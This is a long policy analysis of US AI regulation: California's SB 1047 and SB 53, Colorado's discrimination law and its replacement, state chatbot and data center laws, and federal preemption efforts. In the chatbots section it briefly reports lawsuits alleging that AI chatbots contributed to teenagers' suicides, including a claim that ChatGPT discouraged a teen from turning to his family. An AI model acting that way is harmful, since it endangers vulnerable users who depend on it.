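In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks", which shows how a governor can use present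 harms to argue against a law on catastrophic ones.

His criticism that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system does not fit the bill's text well. Its duties applied to the whole model, but they concerned mass casualties and comparable harms. A company would not have needed a new safety plan each time a customer used its model to summarize emails.

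Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047, that it covered only large models, is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its strictest duties apply to fewer companies. If covering only large models had been the decisive problem, he should have objected more to SB 53. The bills differ much more in what they require. Newsom may have changed his mind after hearing from the experts he appointed, but they gave him no reason to prefer a revenue threshold.

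### How SB 53 became weaker

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to recommend rules for frontier models. One of its three leaders was Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) had listed among SB 1047's critics. The group's final report in June 2025 favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report, but legislators then removed some of what it had recommended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from that September, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Among them, legislators:

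- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- took whistleblower protection away from contractors;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- stopped the attorney general from changing which developers the law covers.

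Legislators made one change in the other direction, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The threshold was originally more than 100, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The September analysis does not identify which opponent requested each change. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the amendments but wanted more, including 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, which they did not get. They also complained that SB 53 singled out large developers, and cited the working group's warning that small companies such as DeepSeek can build risky models. Legislators instead exempted more companies.

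In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets California accept equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reporting, so OpenAI got at most a small part of what it asked for.

Without audits, the state has no routine way to check whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

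### Do warnings protect incumbents?

Some of Anthropic's critics think it warns of catastrophe to burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, the White House adviser and venture investor, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to a senator alarmed by Anthropic's report of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. He wrote, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture".

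In 2023, Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge against AI executives more generally. He wrote that some wanted rules that would create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open models.

Amodei replied to the criticism a week after Sacks's post. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it.

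Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no large technology company publicly supported SB 1047. If large developers had wanted the bill as protection, they should have supported it. Google opposed it unless amended, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta expressed concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed it, according to The Nation (2024), though members do not always agree with their association. Elon Musk supported the bill, and his company xAI would have had to comply with it.

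Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would give the largest companies an unfair advantage. Several of those companies were members of the association, so they were funding opposition to a bill that the association said would help them.

The dispute over SB 53's revenue threshold fits Sacks's theory even less well. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would ask legislators to apply the law to them. TechNet and its allies asked for this, perhaps to make the bill less popular, while Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies.

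A different version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law costs Anthropic little and prevents less careful competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping those practices. Anthropic openly described the result as "a level playing field". But the competitors with the most to lose would be other large developers, such as Meta or xAI, not start-ups. Anthropic would benefit whether or not it believed its warnings.

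A start-up could still suffer later if it trained a very large model and its revenue passed $500 million, because it would face the same duties as Google with a much smaller legal department. However, writing a framework and reporting on each model would cost little compared with training the model, and SB 53 lets the company decide how strict its framework is.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored the bill. He made the subpoena public in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

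OpenAI issued the subpoena in a lawsuit that Musk had brought to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said this raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. He called the subpoena a normal part of a lawsuit and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had asked for it to fit with other rules.

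Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which also supported SB 53, said he had received a subpoena too. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received one. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Encode's brief explains why OpenAI would ask about Musk's money. It is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI would need Calvin's messages about a California bill, unless OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the bill. The timing fits Calvin's account, but it also fits OpenAI's, because the lawsuit had its own schedule. SB 53 passed anyway, and nobody has shown that the subpoenas changed its text. The subpoenas could still deter a small nonprofit from sponsoring the next bill, because even a group with nothing to hide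 has to pay a lawyer to respond to one.

### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities as high. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and said it had followed the law.

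The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company wrote for itself. If the wording is ambiguous, the company can choose the easier reading. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. At about the same time, California's first public summary of AI incidents is due, along with advice from its Department of Technology on whether the thresholds still make sense. The Assembly committee had expected that a dangerous model might need less computing power as training became more efficient. The department can only recommend changes, which legislators would have to pass.

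Congress could displace both laws by passing a bill like the Senate draft of September 2026.

### How much framing explains

The catastrophic frame passes most of the four tests for having influenced whom these laws cover. AI executives signed their statement on extinction in May 2023, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bills regulate models instead of their uses, set a computing threshold and define harm by deaths and damage, which fits that frame. Legislators kept the computing threshold after hearing rival proposals, including from Newsom, to regulate particular uses of AI.

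The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cites the executives' statement to explain why experts worry about losing control of AI, and notes that heads of major AI companies had signed it.

But people outside the companies also used this frame. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, and nonprofits sponsored both California bills. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations had already appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Without the companies' warnings, Wiener might have written much the same bill, though he would have found it harder to answer people who called the danger science fiction.

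Opposition explains the move from liability to disclosure better than the working group's influence does. The legislature's own analysis attributes the September 2025 cuts to an effort to satisfy opponents, which is unusually clear evidence that opposition caused them. The working group had recommended independent evaluation, so its influence doesn't explain why the bill lost its audits.

It is harder to tell whether the opponents persuaded anybody. Their warnings about innovation did not stop the legislature from passing SB 1047, but Newsom repeated some of them in his veto message. Legislators needed his signature in 2025, so they may have weakened SB 53 without changing their minds about SB 1047. If so, the opponents only needed to persuade Newsom, or to give him a defensible reason for a veto he already wanted.

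Hochul had the same power in New York. She presented her changes as building on California's law to create "a unified benchmark", which is the patchwork argument applied to two states. Uniformity cannot fully explain her changes, because she kept New York's 72-hour deadline and its higher penalty for repeat violations. Uniformity also did not require removing the ban on releasing dangerous models, since a company could have obeyed the stricter New York rule and still complied with California's law.

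## Comparison: state laws on discrimination, children and data centers

The frontier-model laws of California and New York deal with catastrophes that have not happened. States have also legislated on harms that people say AI is causing now. Companies helped narrow the country's broadest law against AI discrimination before it took effect, but since 2025 they have mostly lost ground in resisting laws on chatbots for children and data centers.

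### What the states passed

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports counts from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Babwah Brennen directs. The center counts data center laws separately from other AI laws.

| Laws enacted by states | All of 2025 | 2026, to July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 159 | 109 |
| Laws on companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
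| Data center laws | 37 | 28 |

Of the 14 states that passed chatbot laws in 2026, Republicans fully controlled eight and Democrats controlled the other six. The table has no row for discrimination because the center gives no count for it, but Babwah Brennen writes that broad protection against discrimination by algorithms nearly collapsed in 2026.

Counts of proposed bills are harder to match to harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) put 11.7 percent of that year's state AI bills under automated or high-risk decisions, 9.6 percent under employment and 3.8 percent under chatbots. Its categories include technologies, sectors such as health, and policy tools such as task forces, so a bill on biased hiring software could fit at least two. It had no category for children or data centers.

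State legislators clearly paid more attention to chatbots in 2026, when they introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, says no other kind of AI bill became law nearly as often. Babwah Brennen counts slightly more than 100 chatbot bills. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, which Rafal Fryc co-wrote, lists only those that passed at least one chamber, so it is a better guide to which bills had a chance of becoming law.

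### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination.

Part of the industry had wanted a law like this. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill originated in model legislation from a human resources technology company. Workday, which sells human resources software, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut but not in Colorado. Connecticut's bill influenced Colorado's, and Workday congratulated Polis for signing the Colorado bill.

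The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, opposed the bill. It warned that people would appeal any decision they disliked, because they could not tell whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. That is plausible, but in saying so the association conceded the supporters' main point, that people cannot detect this kind of discrimination without information from the company.

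Polis too criticized the bill, writing in his signing letter that it created a "complex compliance regime" with narrow exceptions for small businesses and warning of a patchwork of state laws, according to Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. Soon afterward, Polis, bill sponsor Robert Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise the law.

The argument came to center on small businesses. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, asked legislators to exempt start-ups from the law's assessments. In August 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) warned that parts of a proposed replacement for the law would also impose "unsustainable compliance costs" on small businesses.

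The day before legislators met that month to reconsider the law, the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank unrelated to Common Sense Media, published a study projecting that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cited these figures and reported the Chamber's own estimate, based on the same method, that similar rules nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI. But Colorado has less than 2 percent of the country's people, so job losses at the institute's projected rate would exceed two million nationwide. The two estimates may measure different effects, but a legislator who heard both would have little idea how many jobs the law would eliminate.

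The institute acknowledged that its study mostly left out the effects on consumers, which were the reason for the law. A month earlier, Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* (2025) had defended the law, arguing that people lose jobs, loans and care, often without knowing that AI was involved, because of hidden algorithms that may use incorrect or biased information. Scherer thought the law's exemption for small businesses was already much too broad.

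Legislators seemed close to a deal that August, but it collapsed overnight. Rodriguez said business, labor and consumer groups had agreed, and that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", according to The Colorado Sun. If he was right, the deal collapsed over liability, not the cost to small businesses. Legislators instead postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, by votes of 48 to 14 and 29 to 3 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Most of the votes against the delay came from Democrats who thought the legislature was giving in to technology companies.

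In October Polis appointed an 18-member group to propose a replacement. *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended such a group and that the group met partly behind closed doors. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing among other things that the law would hit small businesses and start-ups hardest. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement.

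The replacement, SB 26-189, passed in May in less than two weeks, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. The table draws on Woodruff and on a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and businesses must take reasonable care | No separate duty, though older discrimination laws still apply |
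| Checking the system | Risk programs and impact assessments | None required |
| Telling people before a decision | Details of the system's purpose and the data it uses | A notice that the business uses it |
| After a rejection | An explanation, correction of wrong data and an appeal | An explanation, correction of wrong data and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the violation, until 2030 |

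A job applicant rejected by hiring software can still learn that the software played a part and ask a person to review the decision. But the employer no longer has to check beforehand whether the software treats some groups worse, and an applicant who knows only her own result can rarely detect such a pattern. Rodriguez called the replacement "more of a notice bill", according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026).

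After two years of argument about small businesses, the new law has no exemption for them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that legislators removed it, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirms in *A view from DC* that the law applies to organizations of any size. The old exemption mainly spared small employers the assessments and risk programs, which the new law dropped for everyone. Large companies therefore got the relief that campaigners had sought in the name of small ones. Legislators could have protected only small businesses by raising the size limit and keeping the assessments for everyone else.

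Rodriguez blamed the 2024 law's failure on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, according to Kiowa County Press' *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. He later said that the law had been aggressive and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported. Money, a lawsuit, a reluctant governor and the small-business argument all worked against the law, so the outcome cannot show how much the small-business argument contributed.

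The industry did not get everything it wanted. The law divides liability under existing discrimination laws between developers and the businesses using their systems, according to each one's fault, and voids contracts that shift it. A coalition of unions and consumer groups called the bill "a good first step" and welcomed it as a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, was more critical, objecting in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the law.

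The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the dispute is now about the rules that Weiser's office is writing. Under an October 2026 draft, the state would presume that software influenced a manager's decision to reject an applicant if the software recommended the rejection and the manager read the recommendation. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the manager may have reached the same conclusion independently. The draft lets a business present evidence of that, but he wants the presumption removed. He also wants at least a year to comply and an official estimate of the rules' cost. EPIC told the same office that many of the draft rules would let businesses avoid responsibility. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy suggesting that federal law may preempt even this narrower law, according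 to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

### Chatbots and children

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. In September Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee.

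That month, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. SB 243 required operators to make clear that the chatbot is not human, have a plan for users who mention suicide, and protect minors from sexual content. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers.

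TechNet and other trade associations opposed AB 1064 as too broad. Without denying that children were at risk, the companies could argue that the bill would take a useful product away from millions of them. In October Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064 for a similar reason, warning that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using such products.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, jointly proposed a California ballot measure. It included age checks, parental controls, independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. It did not include a right for families to sue, although lawsuits by two families had done much to publicize the problem.

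Meta has supported laws that require app stores to verify users' ages. Such laws place the main duty on Apple and Google, which run the stores, and do not cover how Meta's chatbots talk to children.

The 14 laws of 2026 mostly build on those California and New York enacted in 2025. Babwah Brennen reports that the parties disagree about age verification and parental supervision, with Republican-backed bills more likely to include strong requirements for them. In June 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed two California bills that would add age verification and other duties. Babwah Brennen describes a California bill that would also require companies to assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it, a duty similar to one Colorado had just removed from its discrimination law.

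Colorado passed a chatbot safety law in 2026, the same year it narrowed its discrimination law. The same legislators and governor did both, so neither the state's politics nor a general dislike of AI regulation can explain why they treated the two harms differently. However, a warning that a chatbot is not human costs a company very little. The number of chatbot laws shows that legislators wanted to act, but it is weaker evidence of how much they made companies change.

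### Data centers

A data center needs land, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling, so its developer usually needs permission from local officials, who see the neighbors in their daily lives. By July 2026, according to Babwah Brennen, dozens of cities had paused data center development and a handful had permanently banned it.

For about 15 years, state legislators had done little about data centers except give them tax breaks. They passed 27 new laws in the first half of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026, but the content of the laws changed. Oklahoma required utilities to charge data centers a fair share of the costs of serving them, including costs that remain if a data center closes. Alabama gave its utility regulator a process for reviewing large power contracts, and Idaho limited where data centers could buy water for cooling. Washington State ended a tax exemption for replacement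 equipment.

Two legislatures went further and passed moratoria, which temporarily stop new projects. Maine's governor vetoed the first. New York's legislature passed the other in 2026, and as of early July Governor Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed it. Under a moratorium, power and water use are reasons to stop building, whereas Oklahoma's law lets a project go ahead as long as it covers its own costs.

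The industry answers that data centers bring construction jobs and tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's biggest cluster of data centers, gets a substantial part of its budget from them. But a utility may spread the cost of new power lines over customers in several counties, most of which receive nothing from the project. Tax breaks also weaken the industry's argument because they reduce the revenue a state collects.

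In June 2026, as the debate over electricity bills grew, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that the company said probably came from China. One group had generated social media comments and images claiming that data centers were raising families' electricity prices. The other had criticized American tariffs. OpenAI connected this second group to a network of accounts that was probably also spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

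OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", meaning that the campaign hardly reached anyone outside the accounts running it. It also called the debate legitimate and said the accounts had exploited existing concerns. OpenAI made these admissions even though it needs data centers and gains if their critics look like tools of a foreign government. A campaign that almost nobody saw cannot explain why dozens of American cities paused construction. The truth of the claim about prices does not depend on whether people in China repeated it, and anyone can check it against utilities' costs and rates.

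### What state committees wrote

Many states ask a committee to study AI before they legislate. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined all 18 reports that such committees had published. For each sector, such as health, they gave a report two points if it discussed AI's benefits in depth, one if it mentioned them briefly and none if it didn't mention them. They scored risks the same way. In government services, benefits scored 30 of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. In agriculture, no report mentioned any risk.

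Discrimination was among the most common risks, appearing in 61 percent of the reports. Environmental harm appeared in 16 percent, and so did cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. No report discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, when AI executives' warnings of catastrophe were already well known, so the warnings seem to have had little effect on these committees.

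The committees described harms as individual instead of systemic, according to Migineishvili and colleagues. They treated bias, for example, as a fault that a risk assessment could find in a particular model. If they had treated it as systemic, they would also have asked whether a bank should automate its lending decisions at all if its past decisions were unfair. In their reports, the committees largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. New Jersey's report warned that the longer the state waited to expand its use of AI, the harder expanding it would become.

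Industry was well represented in this work. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups. Industry's involvement may have influenced what the committees wrote, and so may their instructions. Ten of the 18 reports listed better government operations as a reason for studying AI, and a committee asked how the state can use AI is unlikely to recommend against using it. The study also compares the reports with research chosen because it catalogs AI's risks, so some gaps between the two are almost inevitable.

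Towns could realistically refuse data centers because developers already need permits, which a town can deny. A job applicant who distrusts hiring software has no similar procedure for refusing it, and if she withdraws her application, she gives up her chance at the job.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Discrimination | Chatbots and children | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the harm | Low, because people rarely know that software affected a decision | High after the lawsuits | High: buildings, noise and electricity bills |
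| Identifiable victims | Few, and hard to prove | Named teenagers, with parents who testify | Neighbors and electricity customers |
| Organized opponents | Unions, consumer and civil rights groups | Parents and children's groups | Residents' groups and local officials |
| Available remedy | Costly checks by many kinds of business | Warnings, age checks and crisis plans | Refusing permits or charging the full cost |
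| Result by mid-2026 | Colorado repealed its main duties | 14 new laws in six months | Local pauses, new charges and two moratorium bills |

The pattern roughly fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since companies did best on the harm that voters found hardest to see. Changes over time also fit the theory. Data centers received tax breaks for years while few people paid attention, and began to lose them once neighbors and electricity customers noticed. Colorado's final rewrite came from partly closed meetings and passed, as The Colorado Sun put it, "with little fanfare".

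Yet Colorado's law drew attention in 2025, when people shouted about it in the halls of the Capitol and newspapers reported each failed deal. The people shouting were mostly lobbyists and legislators, so the shouting doesn't show that voters were paying attention. To test the theory, a researcher would need to measure voters' attention, perhaps through letters to legislators or local polls, rather than infer from the industry's win that the public wasn't watching.

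Discrimination also has some identifiable victims. Derek Mobley, who says Workday's software helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs, is suing the company for discrimination. Workday denies the claim. His case has been widely covered in the press but has not led many states to pass laws. A named victim may matter less than how obvious the harm is, and a child's death needs much less explaining than a statistical difference in rejections.

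Other differences between the cases could explain the results without framing. Colorado's discrimination law affected banks, hospitals and ordinary employers, so it had many more opponents than a rule for companies that run companion chatbots. The parties had long disagreed about discrimination, but both wanted to protect children. The president's December 2025 order also listed child safety and data center infrastructure among the subjects on which federal law should not override state law. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have encouraged states to choose those subjects. The order cannot be the whole reason, because California and New York had already passed their chatbot laws and Colorado had already postponed its discrimination law.

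The three cases differ in at least seven ways, so almost any of these explanations can be made to fit. The cases are also not a random sample, since they were chosen because they turned out differently. Colorado's two laws of 2026 are better evidence because so much else was the same, but they are only one pair. A more convincing study would follow one kind of bill, such as one on hiring software, through many states and check whether legislators weaken it less often where a local case has recently been in the news.

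## Case study: the campaign for a single federal rule in the United States

Colorado and New York each weakened a law its own legislature had passed. Companies would gain much more from an act of Congress that displaced dozens of state laws at once. Their allies in Washington have tried to pass one since the spring of 2025, relying mainly on the patchwork argument, but had not succeeded as of early December 2026.

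### From a company's letter to a president's order

OpenAI argued for a single federal rule when it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and both OpenAI and Google made the same argument in their comments on the AI Action Plan. Similar wording later appeared in official texts.

| Date | Speaker or text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2024 | OpenAI's letter to Scott Wiener | "a patchwork of state laws" |
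| March 13, 2025 | Google's comment to the White House | "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules" |
| May 8, 2025 | Altman, to a Senate committee | "50 different sets of regulation" |
| November 18, 2025 | Trump, on Truth Social | "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's executive order | "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" |
| December 2025 | Senator Marsha Blackburn, announcing a federal AI bill | "the patchwork of state laws" |

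The order's phrase most closely matches Trump's own post from three weeks earlier. Governor Polis of Colorado had also warned of a patchwork in May 2024, three months before OpenAI's letter, so politicians did not need to get the word from an AI company.

The remedy is harder to trace to the companies. In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" without new AI rules. When a senator asked Altman about a ten-year learning period for the states, he said he was not sure what that meant, but that "one federal approach" sounded great to him. House Republicans published their text three days later, so they had presumably started drafting it before he spoke.

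The House version would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. OpenAI and Google had asked in March for relief from state rules on frontier models. The House version would also have shielded a landlord's tenant-screening software, which neither company had mentioned.

### What a patchwork costs

The patchwork argument concerns the cost of differences between state laws, which is smaller than the total cost of complying with them. Suppose a company spends $1 million to comply with the strictest state's law, and another $100,000 for each of nine other states with different forms and deadlines. A national law as strict as the strictest state's would save it $900,000. A weaker national law would save it more, but the extra saving would come from the weaker rules.

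Few estimates separate these two costs. The projection that Colorado's discrimination law would eliminate 40,000 jobs covered only that law, so it can't show what a second, different law would add. A 2022 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, came closer. It estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, companies would pay about $100 billion a year to comply with out-of-state laws. Only three states had such a law at the time, and many of the states that later passed one borrowed from one another's texts, which makes compliance cheaper than the study estimated.

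State AI laws often differ but rarely contradict each other. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer can satisfy both states by reporting within 72 hours. A 2025 Texas law forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate. Colorado's 2024 law also covered unintentional discrimination, so a company that obeyed it would have had little trouble complying with the Texas law.

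State laws would contradict each other if one required chatbots to check identity documents and another prohibited companies from collecting them. Even without a contradiction, states that define a companion chatbot differently can create extra work for a company, because its lawyers have to read every definition. That burden is heavier for a start-up with one lawyer than for Google. This is the best version of the argument for a single federal rule, but it supports common definitions at least as well as it supports a moratorium.

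States have made some of their AI laws more alike without a federal rule. Hochul rewrote much of New York's frontier-model law to match California's, and Colorado dropped the duties that had made its discrimination law unusual. But the 14 chatbot laws of 2026 differ on age checks.

The claim about China holds only if state rules slow American developers noticeably, Chinese developers avoid similar delays, and the difference is large enough to affect the race. Altman told the Senate committee that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow his company down, but he gave no figure. China also regulates AI, and since August 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and their developers to register algorithms with the government. A ban on releasing models could plausibly delay American developers by months, but neither California nor New York has one in force.

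Opponents of preemption have two replies that do not depend on these costs. First, states have long regulated insurance, employment and consumer fraud, and AI is now part of all three. Second, in 2025 Congress proposed to stop state rules without writing any of its own, so a family with a complaint about a chatbot would have lost a state remedy without gaining a federal one. A supporter could point out that the House text would have left general laws against fraud and discrimination in place.

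### Why the moratorium failed

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill of more than a thousand pages that included the moratorium. In June Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had not known about the provision when she voted for the bill and would have opposed it. The House's approval therefore does not prove that the patchwork argument had persuaded a majority.

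Republicans had chosen a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, but the same procedure limits such bills to taxing and spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund. This gave senators from rural states a second worry, that their states could lose broadband money.

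Several Republicans publicly objected, for different reasons. Blackburn represents Tennessee, which is home to the country music industry and in 2024 passed a law against using AI to imitate performers' voices. At a hearing on May 21, she said that her state needed those protections and that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed protections of its own. Josh Hawley of Missouri said that, as a matter of federalism, states should be able to "try out different regimes". Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said, "Let the states experiment." Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision.

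On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But a law would lose the exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any rule imposes some burden, and children's groups and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said the clause would make the protections worthless.

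Blackburn withdrew the next day. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that states had to remain free to act until Congress passed laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Cantwell said afterward that states could keep fighting robocalls and deepfakes.

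Fewer senators rejected the patchwork argument than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium because he was going to lose without Blackburn's support and the party wanted to finish the budget bill by July 4. The June 29 compromise is better evidence of what moved senators. It shows that Cruz thought he could win with concessions that protected children and artists, and he offered none on states' rights that would have satisfied Johnson or Hawley.

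Senators' statements do not prove that the frames they used changed their minds. Blackburn represented musicians before anyone proposed a moratorium, and in August she announced a run for governor, an office with an interest in preserving state power. Still, each frame gave Republicans a respectable way to oppose a provision that the White House and much of the industry wanted.

The industry was also divided. In a *New York Times* article on June 5, Amodei called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency rule instead. Senators who opposed the moratorium could therefore cite the head of a leading AI company.

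### An order, and bills with something to offer

Trump tried again without Congress. He opens *Executive Order 14365* (2025) with America's "dominance across many domains" and accuses his predecessor of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He then argues that the patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most, and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws, a method close to the one the Senate had just rejected.

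The order also shows the influence of the people who had defeated the moratorium. It promises that a national framework will protect children and respect copyrights, and it excludes child safety laws from the preemption that Trump asked Congress to enact. Blackburn announced a national AI bill that month and complained about the patchwork of state laws. She had asked all along for federal protections to come first, so her bill does not necessarily mean that she had been persuaded by the argument against a patchwork.

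Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order. EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law. Its claim that no agency can erase one is too broad, because a valid federal regulation can displace state law where Congress has given an agency that power. Congress has not yet given any agency general power over AI models.

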